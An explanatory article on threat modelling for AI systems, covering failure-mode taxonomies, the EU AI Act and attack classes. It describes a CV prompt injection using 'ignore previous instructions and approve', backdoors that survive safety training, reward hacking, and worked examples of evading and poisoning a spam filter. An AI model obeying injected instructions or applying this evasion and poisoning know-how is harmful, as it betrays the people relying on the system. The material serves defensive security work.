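# Classifying the vulnerabilities of AI systems and finding them by threat modelling before deployment

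## What do vulnerability, threat and failure mode mean for an AI system?

Threat modelling means describing a system, listing what could go wrong, deciding what to do about each item, and checking the result. Software companies adopted it around 2000 to find security flaws while a product was still being designed. Development teams now also use it for AI systems. To know what kinds of failure to look for, they use taxonomies, classifications with stated rules for putting each item in a category. An AI system can fail because somebody attacks it, but it can also do unintended harm, as when a medical model trained on images from one hospital's scanner misreads images from another's. Security engineers developed most of the vocabulary with ordinary programs in mind, and some of it fits AI badly.

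### The life of a machine-learning system

Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules that someone has written out. Developers collect the examples and run a training algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside a model (its parameters, or weights) until the model makes few errors on those examples. They then test the model on examples it has not seen and build it into a product that people use. An attack or an accident can spoil any of these steps.

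When developers collect data, they have to protect its content and origin, and the privacy of the people who appear in it. Large language models, which learn to predict text, need so much of it that their developers scrape the open web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes one way an attacker can tamper with this data. Some publishers distribute a data set as a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace the pages.

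Training exposes the labels on the examples, the algorithm's code and the model's parameters to attack. A language model is often trained in several rounds, first by pre-training on raw internet text, then by fine-tuning on sample answers written by people, and then by reinforcement learning, which steers the model towards the answers people prefer when they compare several. Each round has its own data and contributors, any of whom could tamper with that data. Testing needs protection too, because a test is worth little if its conditions differ from those of real use or if the test examples have leaked into the training data.

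At deployment, the developers connect the model to other software. The weights are now worth stealing, as is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's text. Once the product is in use, the assets to protect also include users' private data, the correctness of the output and the service itself. The training data needs protection again too, because a model can leak it. An attacker who works out that a person's record was in the training set of a study on a rare disease learns something about that person's health without seeing the record.

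In real systems, these stages can overlap. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, kept learning from its conversations, so its users were also training it. They corrupted it in less than a day, and Microsoft took it down. With generative AI, which produces text or images, different companies often handle different stages. A firm that builds on another company's language model may know very little about the data it was trained on.

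### Five terms and one case

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiting tool that gives a language model an instruction to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, followed by the text of the CV. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

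A *weakness* is a property of a design, model or data set that could let a failure happen. The recruiting tool's weakness is that its language model receives the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's CV as one run of text. Every product that uses such a model shares this weakness, but in many of them it does no damage. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a particular system that can be triggered and lead to harm. The recruiting tool has one if it accepts CVs from strangers and sends out invitations based on the score alone. A *threat* is a possible event, together with its source, that would trigger the vulnerability, such as an applicant submitting a CV with a hidden instruction in it. The *failure mode* is the distinct way the system goes wrong. Here it is indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows an attacker's instructions that arrive in content it reads. The *harm* is what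 people then suffer, in this case an employer wasting an interview that a better applicant would have had.

Official definitions differ on whether a vulnerability needs an attacker. MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, part of a widely used list of software and hardware weaknesses, defines a vulnerability as a flaw that someone can exploit, causing damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* collects more than a dozen definitions, and several cover a weakness that an event may "accidentally trigger". The field's founding paper, *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), also used a broad definition, in which a threat is any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system's resources.

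The broad reading suits AI better, as the recruiting tool shows. An honest security engineer might mention in a CV, as a professional achievement, having stopped attacks that used the phrase "ignore previous instructions and approve". The model might react to that sentence just as it reacts to the hidden one. The weakness, vulnerability and failure would be the same in both cases, and only the source of the threat would differ. In practice, people use these terms more loosely than any glossary does. Shostack observed in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) that people use "threat" to mean both the attacker and the thing that might go wrong.

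### What attackers are after, and what they know

Security engineers sort the things they protect under three properties. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint Microsoft and Harvard taxonomy of attacks and accidents, adapts these properties to AI. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised parties can access the data, the algorithm and the model. Researchers breached the confidentiality of a credit-risk model on the online service BigML by recovering it with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes. *Integrity* means that only authorised parties can modify the system, and *availability* means that authorised parties can reach it. An attacker can threaten availability by sending inputs that make a model use far more computing time than usual.

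The 2019 wording for integrity is too narrow. Siva Kumar and colleagues list an attack under integrity in which someone adds noise to an X-ray image and the model's reading changes from normal to abnormal, but the attacker modifies only the image, not the system. Vassilev and colleagues treat any deliberate interference that forces a system to perform against its intended objectives as an integrity violation, so their wording covers the X-ray attack. They also say "privacy" where most security engineers say "confidentiality".

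Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and the model's architecture. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only send queries and see the answers, as any customer can. A *gray-box* attack is anything in between; the attacker may know the architecture, for example, but not the parameters. (Siva Kumar and colleagues instead call an attack white-box if the attacker knows either the algorithm or the model's source code.) Full knowledge is a strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test a defence against the worst case.

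White-box results still matter when a company keeps its model's weights secret. An attacker can sometimes extract a working copy of the model through queries alone and then study the copy. Some attacks also carry over from one model to another, so a string of text found by experimenting on a freely downloadable model can work against a closed one.

### Why ordinary software security does not carry over directly

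When a conventional program misbehaves, a programmer can usually find the lines of code responsible. A trained model has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of parameters that nobody chose. Every statistical model makes some errors, so a single wrong answer does not prove that there is a flaw, and whoever reports a problem has to show that it recurs. Keeping intruders out also helps less than it does with conventional software. In seven of the eleven kinds of attack that Siva Kumar and colleagues tabulated, the attacker breaches no access controls and sends queries or data much as a legitimate user would. Cryptographers can prove some of their algorithms secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that no such proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new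 attack may defeat them.

Language models pose a further difficulty because data can act as instructions. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) places prompt injection in a long line of attacks that mix data with commands, and gives the example of an e-mail assistant that receives a message ordering it to forward mail. The best-known older example is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database code into, for example, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it.

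David C accepts that prompt injection resembles SQL injection but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because it suggests that the same fix will work. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the text can never run as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. Developers can make an attack harder by training the model to give priority to certain instructions or by marking which passages are data, but David C doubts that such measures will ever stop prompt injection completely. David C instead advises teams to assume that an attacker may gain control of the model's output, work out the worst the attacker could do with the connected tools, and limit those tools with ordinary code. If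 the remaining risk is still too high, the task may be a poor one for a language model. Finding this out costs much less before the system is built.

AI systems are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A software company can fix a flaw in one place and ship the update, but to remove the influence of bad training data exactly, developers have to retrain the model, either from scratch or from an earlier saved state. Quicker methods exist, with weaker guarantees. Researchers have also planted backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a chosen phrase) that survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. Since one large model may underlie many applications, a fault in it can appear in products whose makers cannot correct it.

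These differences have left people unsure what should count as a vulnerability in a model. Ordinary software flaws receive a public identifier through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring and Householder, 2021) uses a thought experiment to explore what would happen if flaws in machine learning received these identifiers too. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) calls for a separate worldwide database, arguing that CVE and related systems suit static flaws in code. The chip maker NVIDIA, which also publishes models and so has a stake in the answer, argues that individual models usually shouldn't receive identifiers because the real vulnerabilities lie in the software around them. That is a fair description of the recruiting tool, where the model's weakness became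 dangerous because of how somebody used it. It is much less convincing for a backdoor, which is in the model's weights and therefore present in every application that uses them.

### Four questions

Many teams organise threat modelling around four questions. The security consultant Adam Shostack and others refined the wording between 2006 and 2014, and *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains what each question is for.

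A team answers "What are we working on?" with a picture of the system, often a data flow diagram, which shows where data enters, what processes it and where it is stored. A whiteboard sketch is enough to begin with. Shostack warns against asking "What are we building?" instead, because teams that ask it tend to reopen decisions about parts that already exist and are hard to change. For the recruiting tool, the picture would include the applicants, the upload page, the prompt, the model, the stored scores and the person who reads them.

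The team answers "What can go wrong?" with a list of threats, including the hidden line in the CV. In answering "What are we going to do about it?", the team turns the list into decisions and work items, which it tracks like any other task. The team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to somebody else. The recruiters might have a person read every CV before sending invitations, or drop the automatic score. A decision to leave something out is also a result. In Shostack's example, a company stops collecting photographs of identity documents at sign-up because securing them costs more than they are worth.

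The question "Did we do a good job?" leads to a review. At first this was a mechanical check that the team had drawn a diagram, found some threats and filed tickets for them. Shostack later added two criteria, whether the participants would do it again and whether outside testers and incident reports turn up fewer problems over time. Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by a group of practitioners, uses the wording "a good enough job" instead. Shostack grants that this helps beginners but finds that it draws attention away from the long run. The question is the hardest of the four to answer honestly, since the diagram and tickets show only the threats a team found, not the ones it missed.

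### From expert judgement to checklists

In 1999 experienced people did threat modelling by thinking hard, according to Shostack + Associates' *Twenty Years of Scaling Threat Modeling*. On 1 April 1999 Kohnfelder and Garg published their paper in an internal Microsoft journal. In it they asked every product team to identify threats during design using STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, it was the first paper to structure the search for threats, and it stayed out of public view for more than a decade. In January 2002 Bill Gates announced a company-wide security initiative, which led to a development process that included threat modelling in its design stage. By 2008 Microsoft's engineers were working in four steps (diagramming, threat enumeration, mitigation and validation) that closely match the four questions. Siva Kumar and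 colleagues reported that by 2019 every Microsoft engineer who built a machine-learning system had a threat model to work through before putting it into production.

The checklist mattered because the second question is hard to answer without one. Microsoft's early sessions relied on brainstorming, and Shostack found that even experts left gaps and that a second session would not reliably produce the same list. Telling engineers to "think like an attacker" did not help; Shostack compares it to telling a security expert to think like a professional chef. A taxonomy gives people a fixed set of categories to check for each part of the drawing. An engineer who has never heard of attacks that reveal who was in the training data can still find them when considering confidentiality, and two teams using the same categories can compare their results.

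A team that works only from a taxonomy also inherits its omissions. *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a University of Wisconsin course chapter, acknowledges such a gap in STRIDE, even though one of the book's authors put the acronym together. If a configuration error makes a medical device injure a patient, none of the six categories describes the injury. Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. Recruiters who relied on that taxonomy alone would find the hidden line in the CV, but they could easily overlook a model that gives low scores to everyone with a career break because few people in its training data had one.

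## Why classify attacks and accidents together?

A team can avoid this gap by working from a list that covers both attacks and accidents. Siva Kumar and colleagues drew one up in 2019, when other classifications covered attacks or accidents but not both. Researchers had by then written more than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning within two years. Siva Kumar and colleagues tested an early version of the list with security and machine-learning teams at Microsoft, 23 external partners, standards organisations and governments. Software developers and lawyers often mistook machine-learning failures for familiar attacks such as data exfiltration, in which an intruder copies data out of a network. The revised version therefore explains where machine learning differs from ordinary software. The paper gives no figures from these trials, so its evidence that the revision reduces this confusion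 is weaker than its evidence that the confusion exists.

### Eleven attacks and six accidents

The taxonomy divides failures by whether an attacker causes them. In an *intentional* failure, an attacker tries to subvert the system, for example to force a wrong classification, infer private training data or steal the algorithm. In an *unintentional* failure, the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The table lists the eleven intentional failures, and its last column shows whether Siva Kumar and colleagues judge that the attacker violates access rights in the traditional technical sense.

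| Attack | What the attacker does | Example | Violates access rights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Alters an input to get a chosen answer | Changing certain characters made a translation model drop a word | No |
| Poisoning | Contaminates the training | Malicious samples, at a rate of 8%, changed the predicted dose of the blood thinner warfarin by 75% for half the patients | No |
| Model inversion | Recovers private features through queries | Researchers rebuilt faces from a name and access to the model, and workers could then pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy | No |
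| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | Researchers predicted a patient's main procedure from details such as age, gender and hospital | No |
| Model stealing | Rebuilds a model from its answers | Researchers copied BigML's credit-risk model | No |
| Reprogramming | Makes a model do a task its creator never intended | Researchers made an image classifier count squares | No |
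| Physical adversarial example | Brings a misleading input into the physical world | Specially patterned sunglasses defeated face recognition | No |
| Malicious provider | Supplies a rigged algorithm and later recovers the customer's training data | Researchers reconstructed faces and text from the model alone | Yes |
| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a model that other people download | One model in a public library had a checksum that did not match its author's | Yes |
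| Backdoor | Trains a model to misbehave when it meets a secret trigger | A classifier read stop signs as speed limits if they carried a special sticker | Yes |
| Exploiting software dependencies | Uses an ordinary bug in supporting software | A corrupt input set off such a bug and caused a misclassification | Yes |

The membership inference example fits its definition poorly, because predicting a person's operation does not reveal whether their record was in the training data. The other examples are clearer, and most come from published experiments.

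The first of the six unintentional failures is *reward hacking*, in which a system that learns from numerical rewards finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt could cover its own camera. A system can also cause *side effects* while reaching its goal, as when a robot moving a box across a room knocks over a vase. *Distributional shift* occurs when a system's environment changes and the system cannot adapt. Researchers trained two systems to reach a goal in a simulation while avoiding lava. When the researchers moved the lava slightly, the systems failed to avoid it.

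*Natural adversarial examples* are unaltered inputs that a model gets wrong, which researchers find by searching for its mistakes. *Common corruptions* are everyday changes to an image, such as fog, noise or a shift in brightness, and they significantly reduce the accuracy of image recognition. *Incomplete testing* means that developers never tried the system in the conditions it would meet. For example, they may not have tested it on a stop sign that the wind has knocked off its post, a more realistic case than an attacker altering the image that a model sees.

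"Formally correct but completely unsafe" fits the robot with the covered camera, which earned its reward exactly as the designers had defined it, but not a model that misreads a sign in fog, because that model's answer is wrong. None of the six categories is specifically about unfair treatment of a group. A recruiting tool that marks down applicants for career breaks would have to go under incomplete testing, where a team might not think to look for it.

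### When the attacker breaks no access rule

The access column mattered to lawyers because many computer-crime laws deal with break-ins. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they were given. A customer who copies a model by sending it ordinary queries may have done neither.

The four attacks with a "yes" raise their own legal problems. If a provider recovers a customer's training data, the contract between them may have permitted the access. For a corrupted model in a public library, Siva Kumar and colleagues leave open whether the library's operators failed in a duty of care if they did not check for tampering, whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers the person who tampered with the model, and whether a developer who used it in good faith is liable to customers.

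Incident responders usually look for evidence such as a stolen password or a suspicious login. The seven attacks marked "no" may leave no such evidence. Microsoft gave its responders a standard process for classifying these vulnerabilities. It also published a "bug bar", a scale that rates machine learning flaws alongside ordinary software flaws, so that a report of either can trigger a similar response.

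The count of seven depends partly on which scenarios Siva Kumar and colleagues had in mind. Poisoning gets a "no" because any Twitter user could talk to Tay, but somebody who wanted to corrupt a hospital's dosage data would probably have to break in or abuse a position of trust. The attack on software dependencies gets a "yes" on the grounds that a trusted party misuses its access, but in the example an adversary only sends in a corrupt input. A team should therefore work out the answer for its own system instead of copying it from the table.

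### One road sign and two causes

Suppose a car reads traffic signs with a model that depends too heavily on small surface details. A prankster arranges stickers on a stop sign so that the model classifies it as a speed limit sign. On another road, mud covers part of a stop sign and the model makes the same mistake. As with the dishonest applicant's CV and the honest engineer's, only the source of the threat differs. In the 2019 taxonomy, however, the stickers are a physical adversarial example and the mud is a common corruption.

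According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a model's output can change unexpectedly because of something that affects the model, its input or its training data, with or without an adversary. For instance, wrong labels in a training set may come from a saboteur or a tired annotator.

The backdoor in the table is a harder case. Its sticker works because somebody trained the model to react to it, and ordinary mud would probably have no effect. But if a resident innocently put a similar sticker on a stop sign, the model might well misread it, and an accident would have triggered a weakness that an attacker had planted. The prankster, by contrast, exploited a weakness that nobody had planted. Whether a failure counts as intentional can therefore depend on whether we consider how the weakness got there or what triggered it.

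Natural adversarial examples are also hard to classify. They count as accidents because nobody has altered the input. But if someone searches for such an input and submits it to fool the system, that person is an active adversary, so the failure meets the definition of intentional.

### Sorting by cause, by weakness or by harm

The best reason to classify attacks and accidents separately is that they differ in likelihood. Mud lands on road signs in patterns unrelated to what confuses the model. If only one pattern in a million confuses it, mud will rarely form that pattern, and engineers can estimate how rarely from ordinary road tests. An attacker searches for that pattern and can put it on a hundred signs. A good score on dirty signs is therefore poor evidence that the model will withstand an attack.

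The defences against attacks and accidents also differ. A road authority can clean muddy signs, and developers can add examples of them to the training data, but a prankster can adapt to the retrained model. Prosecution is an option only for attacks, where it may deter pranksters.

Sorting by weakness is more useful when a team is deciding what to change. If the car also consults a map of known stop signs, it can stop at the junction whether the sign has stickers or mud on it, or has been stolen or blown away. A company that leaves attacks to its security department and accidents to its safety department may end up with two partial fixes, or none if each department expects the other to act. During design, nobody knows who or what will eventually trigger the weakness, and an investigator who has only a single misread sign to examine may never find out.

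Sorting by harm helps people judge how much a failure matters. Siva Kumar and colleagues include a column for what each failure compromises, but it mostly repeats the division by cause, because every accident is listed under "safety of the system" and every attack under one or more of confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attacker's stickers on a stop sign endanger road users as much as mud does, but the column lists only the mud under safety.

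It makes sense for a team building a threat model to identify a weakness first and then list the malicious and innocent events that could trigger it. The team can estimate the likelihood of each event separately and still look for one fix that covers several of them.

### Separate schemes for cause and harm

In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) classify each risk twice, once by cause and once by harm. Their database, part of a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), contains 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing frameworks. They built it partly because different frameworks use the same word for different risks. "Privacy", for example, may refer to preventing a model from leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

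The causal scheme has three variables. *Entity* records whether a decision or action by a human or by an AI system causes the risk. *Intent* is whether the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional). *Timing* is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each variable also has the value "other" for mixed or unclear cases. The prankster's stickers would be classified as human, intentional and post-deployment, while the misreading caused by mud would most naturally be classified as AI, unintentional and post-deployment.

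The current figures come from Version 4, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced on 4 December 2025. Slattery and colleagues found enough information to code 1,480 of the risks by cause:

| Variable | Shares of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Intent | 35% intentional, 35% unintentional, about 30% other |
| Entity | 42% AI, 38% human, 21% other |
| Timing | 13% before deployment, 62% after deployment, 25% other |

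The even split on intent is a reason to look for both kinds of failure, since a team that considered only one would miss many of the risks that others have thought worth listing. But these counts of entries in published frameworks do not measure how often failures happen or how much damage they do. Slattery and colleagues also have not yet tested whether outsiders would code the same risks the same way. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a tool that also applies the three variables to recorded incidents, so readers can compare the listed risks with what has happened.

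"Intentional" is also broader here than in the 2019 taxonomy, so the 35% covers more than attacks. If a company adopts an AI system to cut jobs, the job losses count as intentional because they are an expected outcome of its goal, even though nobody has attacked anything. An AI system can itself be the entity behind an intentional risk.

*Timing* refers to when a risk occurs, so 13% is the share of risks that occur before deployment. Developers may be able to find a flaw during design that harms people only after release, so the figure does not mean that threat modelling before deployment can deal with only 13% of risks.

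The other scheme sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* briefly defines. They include discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage. Cause still affects where some risks go. An attacker's manipulation of a system goes under "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", while a system's unreliability under varying conditions goes under "lack of capability or robustness". The stickers and the mud would again be classified separately, although Slattery and colleagues allow a risk to belong to more than one domain.

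### Misuse, errors and attacks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also uses both approaches. Its Articles 9 and 15 apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI in certain regulated products or for certain listed uses. Filtering job applications is a listed use, so the recruiting tool from the previous section would normally count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 9* starts from harm and requires risk management throughout a system's life. Providers, the companies that develop the system or have it developed, must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use it as intended. They must also evaluate risks that may emerge under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and any others that monitoring finds after release. Article 9 covers only risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design, development or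 technical information. Before release, providers must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance.

The European Commission's *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". This behaviour need not be malicious. For example, a recruiter who is supposed to read every CV might instead reject all applicants below a certain score.

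Article 9 is unevenly drafted on whether providers must address foreseeable misuse. The clause that requires risk-management measures refers back only to the risks of intended use. But a later paragraph requires providers to eliminate or reduce all the risks they have identified and evaluated, as far as technically feasible, and Recital 65 expressly includes foreseeable misuse.

The European Commission's *Article 15* covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, for example through backup plans. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Paragraph 5 covers attacks, including data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial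 examples and confidentiality attacks. Mud on a sign would come under paragraph 4 and the prankster's stickers under paragraph 5.

Paragraph 5 refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", but some attackers break no access rule. For example, job applicants are allowed to upload CVs, and customers are allowed to query a model. If "unauthorised" meant only intruders, the paragraph would exclude many adversarial examples, even though it names them. The word is better read as describing what attackers do to the system, whether or not they were allowed to use it.

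The distinction between attacks and errors has mattered more in practice since the EU amended the Act in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a high-risk system that meets certain conditions of a separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Its provider still has to address accuracy and robustness. If someone turns another company's system into a high-risk one, that company must now tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", a phrase that covers both attacks and accidents. This duty doesn't apply if the company has clearly specified that nobody is to convert the system in this way.

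Articles 9 and 15 do not yet apply. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them, saying that technical standards and national authorities were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with an update from October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by then and the others were still in development. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer's recruiting tool that goes on sale before December 2027 could therefore remain outside both articles unless its design changes significantly.

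## How are deliberate attacks on models classified?

Researchers were studying the attacks that Article 15 names, such as data poisoning and adversarial examples, long before the AI Act. Much of the early work concerned spam filters and intrusion detectors, which face attackers every day. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) proposed three axes for classifying attacks on such systems.

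### Three axes from 2006

Their running example is a program that learns from past network traffic to label each new event as normal or as an intrusion.

*Influence* is whether the attacker interferes with training. A *causative* attack alters the training data, while an *exploratory* attack probes the finished system or analyses it offline. *Specificity* is a continuous scale from *targeted* attacks, where the attacker cares about one input or a handful, to *indiscriminate* attacks, where any mistake of the right kind will do. *Security violation* is the kind of damage done. An integrity attack gets intrusions past the detector, while an availability attack causes so many errors, including false alarms, that the system becomes useless. A later version of the scheme added privacy, for attacks that extract information from the system.

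In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter. They trained it on spam filled with words from legitimate e-mail, so it learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. This attack was causative, indiscriminate and aimed at availability. They also stopped victims from receiving particular messages, which is a targeted attack on availability.

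An attack's position on the axes suggests a defence. Against causative attacks, Barreno and colleagues proposed regularisation, a penalty on complicated models during training. This gives an attacker less to distort but makes the model less able to learn from legitimate data. A targeted attacker has to shift the model's decision boundary past one particular input. Adding some randomness to the boundary's position makes this harder but causes more ordinary errors. Exploratory attackers need information about the model, so defenders can try to withhold it. These proposals from the 2006 paper were speculative, and testing them was left to future research.

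### NIST's five dimensions

The NIST taxonomy AI 100-2, published by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025, is much more detailed. It classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The system is either generative or *predictive*, meaning it assigns labels or numbers to its inputs. The attack happens during either training or deployment, which roughly matches the older division between causative and exploratory attacks. Specificity is no longer a separate axis and appears only in names such as "targeted poisoning".

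Capabilities are what the attacker can control. For predictive systems, they include the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs at the time of use. An attacker may also have nothing but the ability to send queries. For generative systems, the list includes *resource control*, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read while it works. Six classes cover most of the taxonomy:

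| Class | System | Stage | What the attacker controls | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Predictive | Deployment | The input, or only queries | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Predictive | Training | Training data, labels, model or code | Availability, integrity |
| Privacy attacks | Predictive | Deployment | Queries | Privacy |
| Supply-chain attacks | Generative | Training | Training data, or a model that others reuse | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse |
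| Direct prompting | Generative | Deployment | Queries | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse |
| Indirect prompt injection | Generative | Deployment | Documents or pages the model reads | Availability, integrity, privacy |

The same attack often appears in several places in NIST's index because one technique can serve several goals. A team can therefore start with what an outsider could control in its system and look up the attacks this would allow.

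NIST replaced the PDF of the report by Vassilev and colleagues on 1 April 2025 to update the authors' affiliations and improve the descriptions of figures. On 3 June it announced an error on page x, which contains part of the index, so the index's identifiers are worth checking against the main text before citing them. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that concentrates on agents, AI systems that carry out actions through tools, and has a separate index for attacks on them. The draft keeps the classification by stage, goals, capabilities and knowledge, but uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI". Comments close on 18 December 2026, and the 2025 text remains the final version until NIST finishes the new edition.

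### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at the time of use so that a trained model gets it wrong. Researchers call the altered input an *adversarial example*. Let x be the original input, y its correct label, f the model and δ the attacker's change. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker's problem is then:

choose δ to maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

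The limit ε keeps the change small, so that a person would still see a stop sign. Researchers can measure the size of the change, ‖δ‖, as the largest change to any single feature, the straight-line distance between the two inputs, or the number of features changed. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead.

A small spam filter shows how this works. It rates each message from 0 to 1 on three features: sales phrases (x₁), ordinary office vocabulary (x₂) and links (x₃). It then computes

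score = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.5

and blocks the message if the score is above zero. A spammer's message has the values 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, so it scores 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the filter blocks it.

Suppose the spammer can change each feature by at most 0.1. The filter's loss on a spam message rises as the score falls, so the spammer wants the lowest score possible. The spammer therefore reduces the features with positive weights and increases the one with a negative weight. The new values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, which give a score of 1.0 − 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the message gets through. The score has dropped by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6, the limit multiplied by the sum of the weights' sizes.

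There are eight ways to move all three features up or down by 0.1, and only this one gets the message past the filter. The difference between the effects of chosen and random changes grows with the number of features. If the filter had 100 features, each with a weight of either 0.06 or -0.06, the spammer could lower the score by 0.6 by moving each feature by 0.1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.06, far less than the 0.5 needed. An image has many thousands of features, which helps explain how a model can cope with muddy road signs and still fail when an attacker chooses the pattern of changes.

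Over a small enough distance, a neural network behaves almost linearly. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The *fast gradient sign method* moves every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, as the spammer did. *Projected gradient descent* takes many smaller steps and moves the input back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. Black-box attackers can estimate a useful direction from the model's outputs, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

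The most reliable defences have drawbacks. In *adversarial training*, developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. This takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Randomised smoothing* classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. It can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the answer, but only for some inputs.

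### Poisoning

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself so that its later behaviour changes. For data poisoning, the mathematics has two levels because the attacker chooses the data and the developer's training algorithm then chooses the model. Let D be the clean data, P the poisoned examples and θ the model's parameters:

inner problem: θ(P) is the θ that minimises the training loss on D and P together

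outer problem: choose P to maximise A(θ(P))

Here A measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker. Solving this takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to work out what model the training would produce for each candidate P.

Suppose a filter gives every message a suspicion score and sets its cut-off halfway between the average for legitimate messages and the average for spam. Ten legitimate messages average 2 and the spam averages 8, so the cut-off is 5. An attacker adds five messages that score 11 to the legitimate set. The legitimate average rises to 5 and the cut-off to 6.5, so a spam message that scores 6 now gets through. Recalculating the cut-off is the inner problem, and deciding how many messages to add and what they should score is the attacker's outer problem.

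The attacker needs to know the clean data to solve the outer problem exactly. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) assumed that an attacker on a common type of classifier had this knowledge, but conceded that the assumption is generally unrealistic. They pointed out that an attacker could use similar data instead, and that assuming full knowledge shows how much damage the attack could do at worst.

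The main kinds of poisoning differ in the attacker's goal. In *availability poisoning*, the attacker tries to cause errors on all inputs, and developers can usually notice the damage because accuracy falls. *Targeted poisoning* is meant to cause errors on a few chosen inputs. *Backdoor poisoning* is meant to cause wrong answers when a trigger is present and normal answers otherwise, so a test set without the trigger will not expose it. Backdoors are unusual because the attacker needs some control over both the training data and the later inputs. In a *clean-label* attack of any of these kinds, the attacker supplies examples but somebody else labels them, as when a company uses antivirus software to label files that strangers submit.

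An attacker can also poison the model directly. This is a particular danger in *federated learning*, where many participants train on their own data and send updates to a central server, which combines them. A malicious participant can send a harmful update without anyone else seeing the data behind it.

### Privacy attacks

Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model. In *data reconstruction*, the attacker recovers the contents of individual records. In *property inference*, the attacker learns a fact about the data set as a whole, such as the proportion of people in it with a certain illness. *Model extraction* is NIST's term for model stealing.

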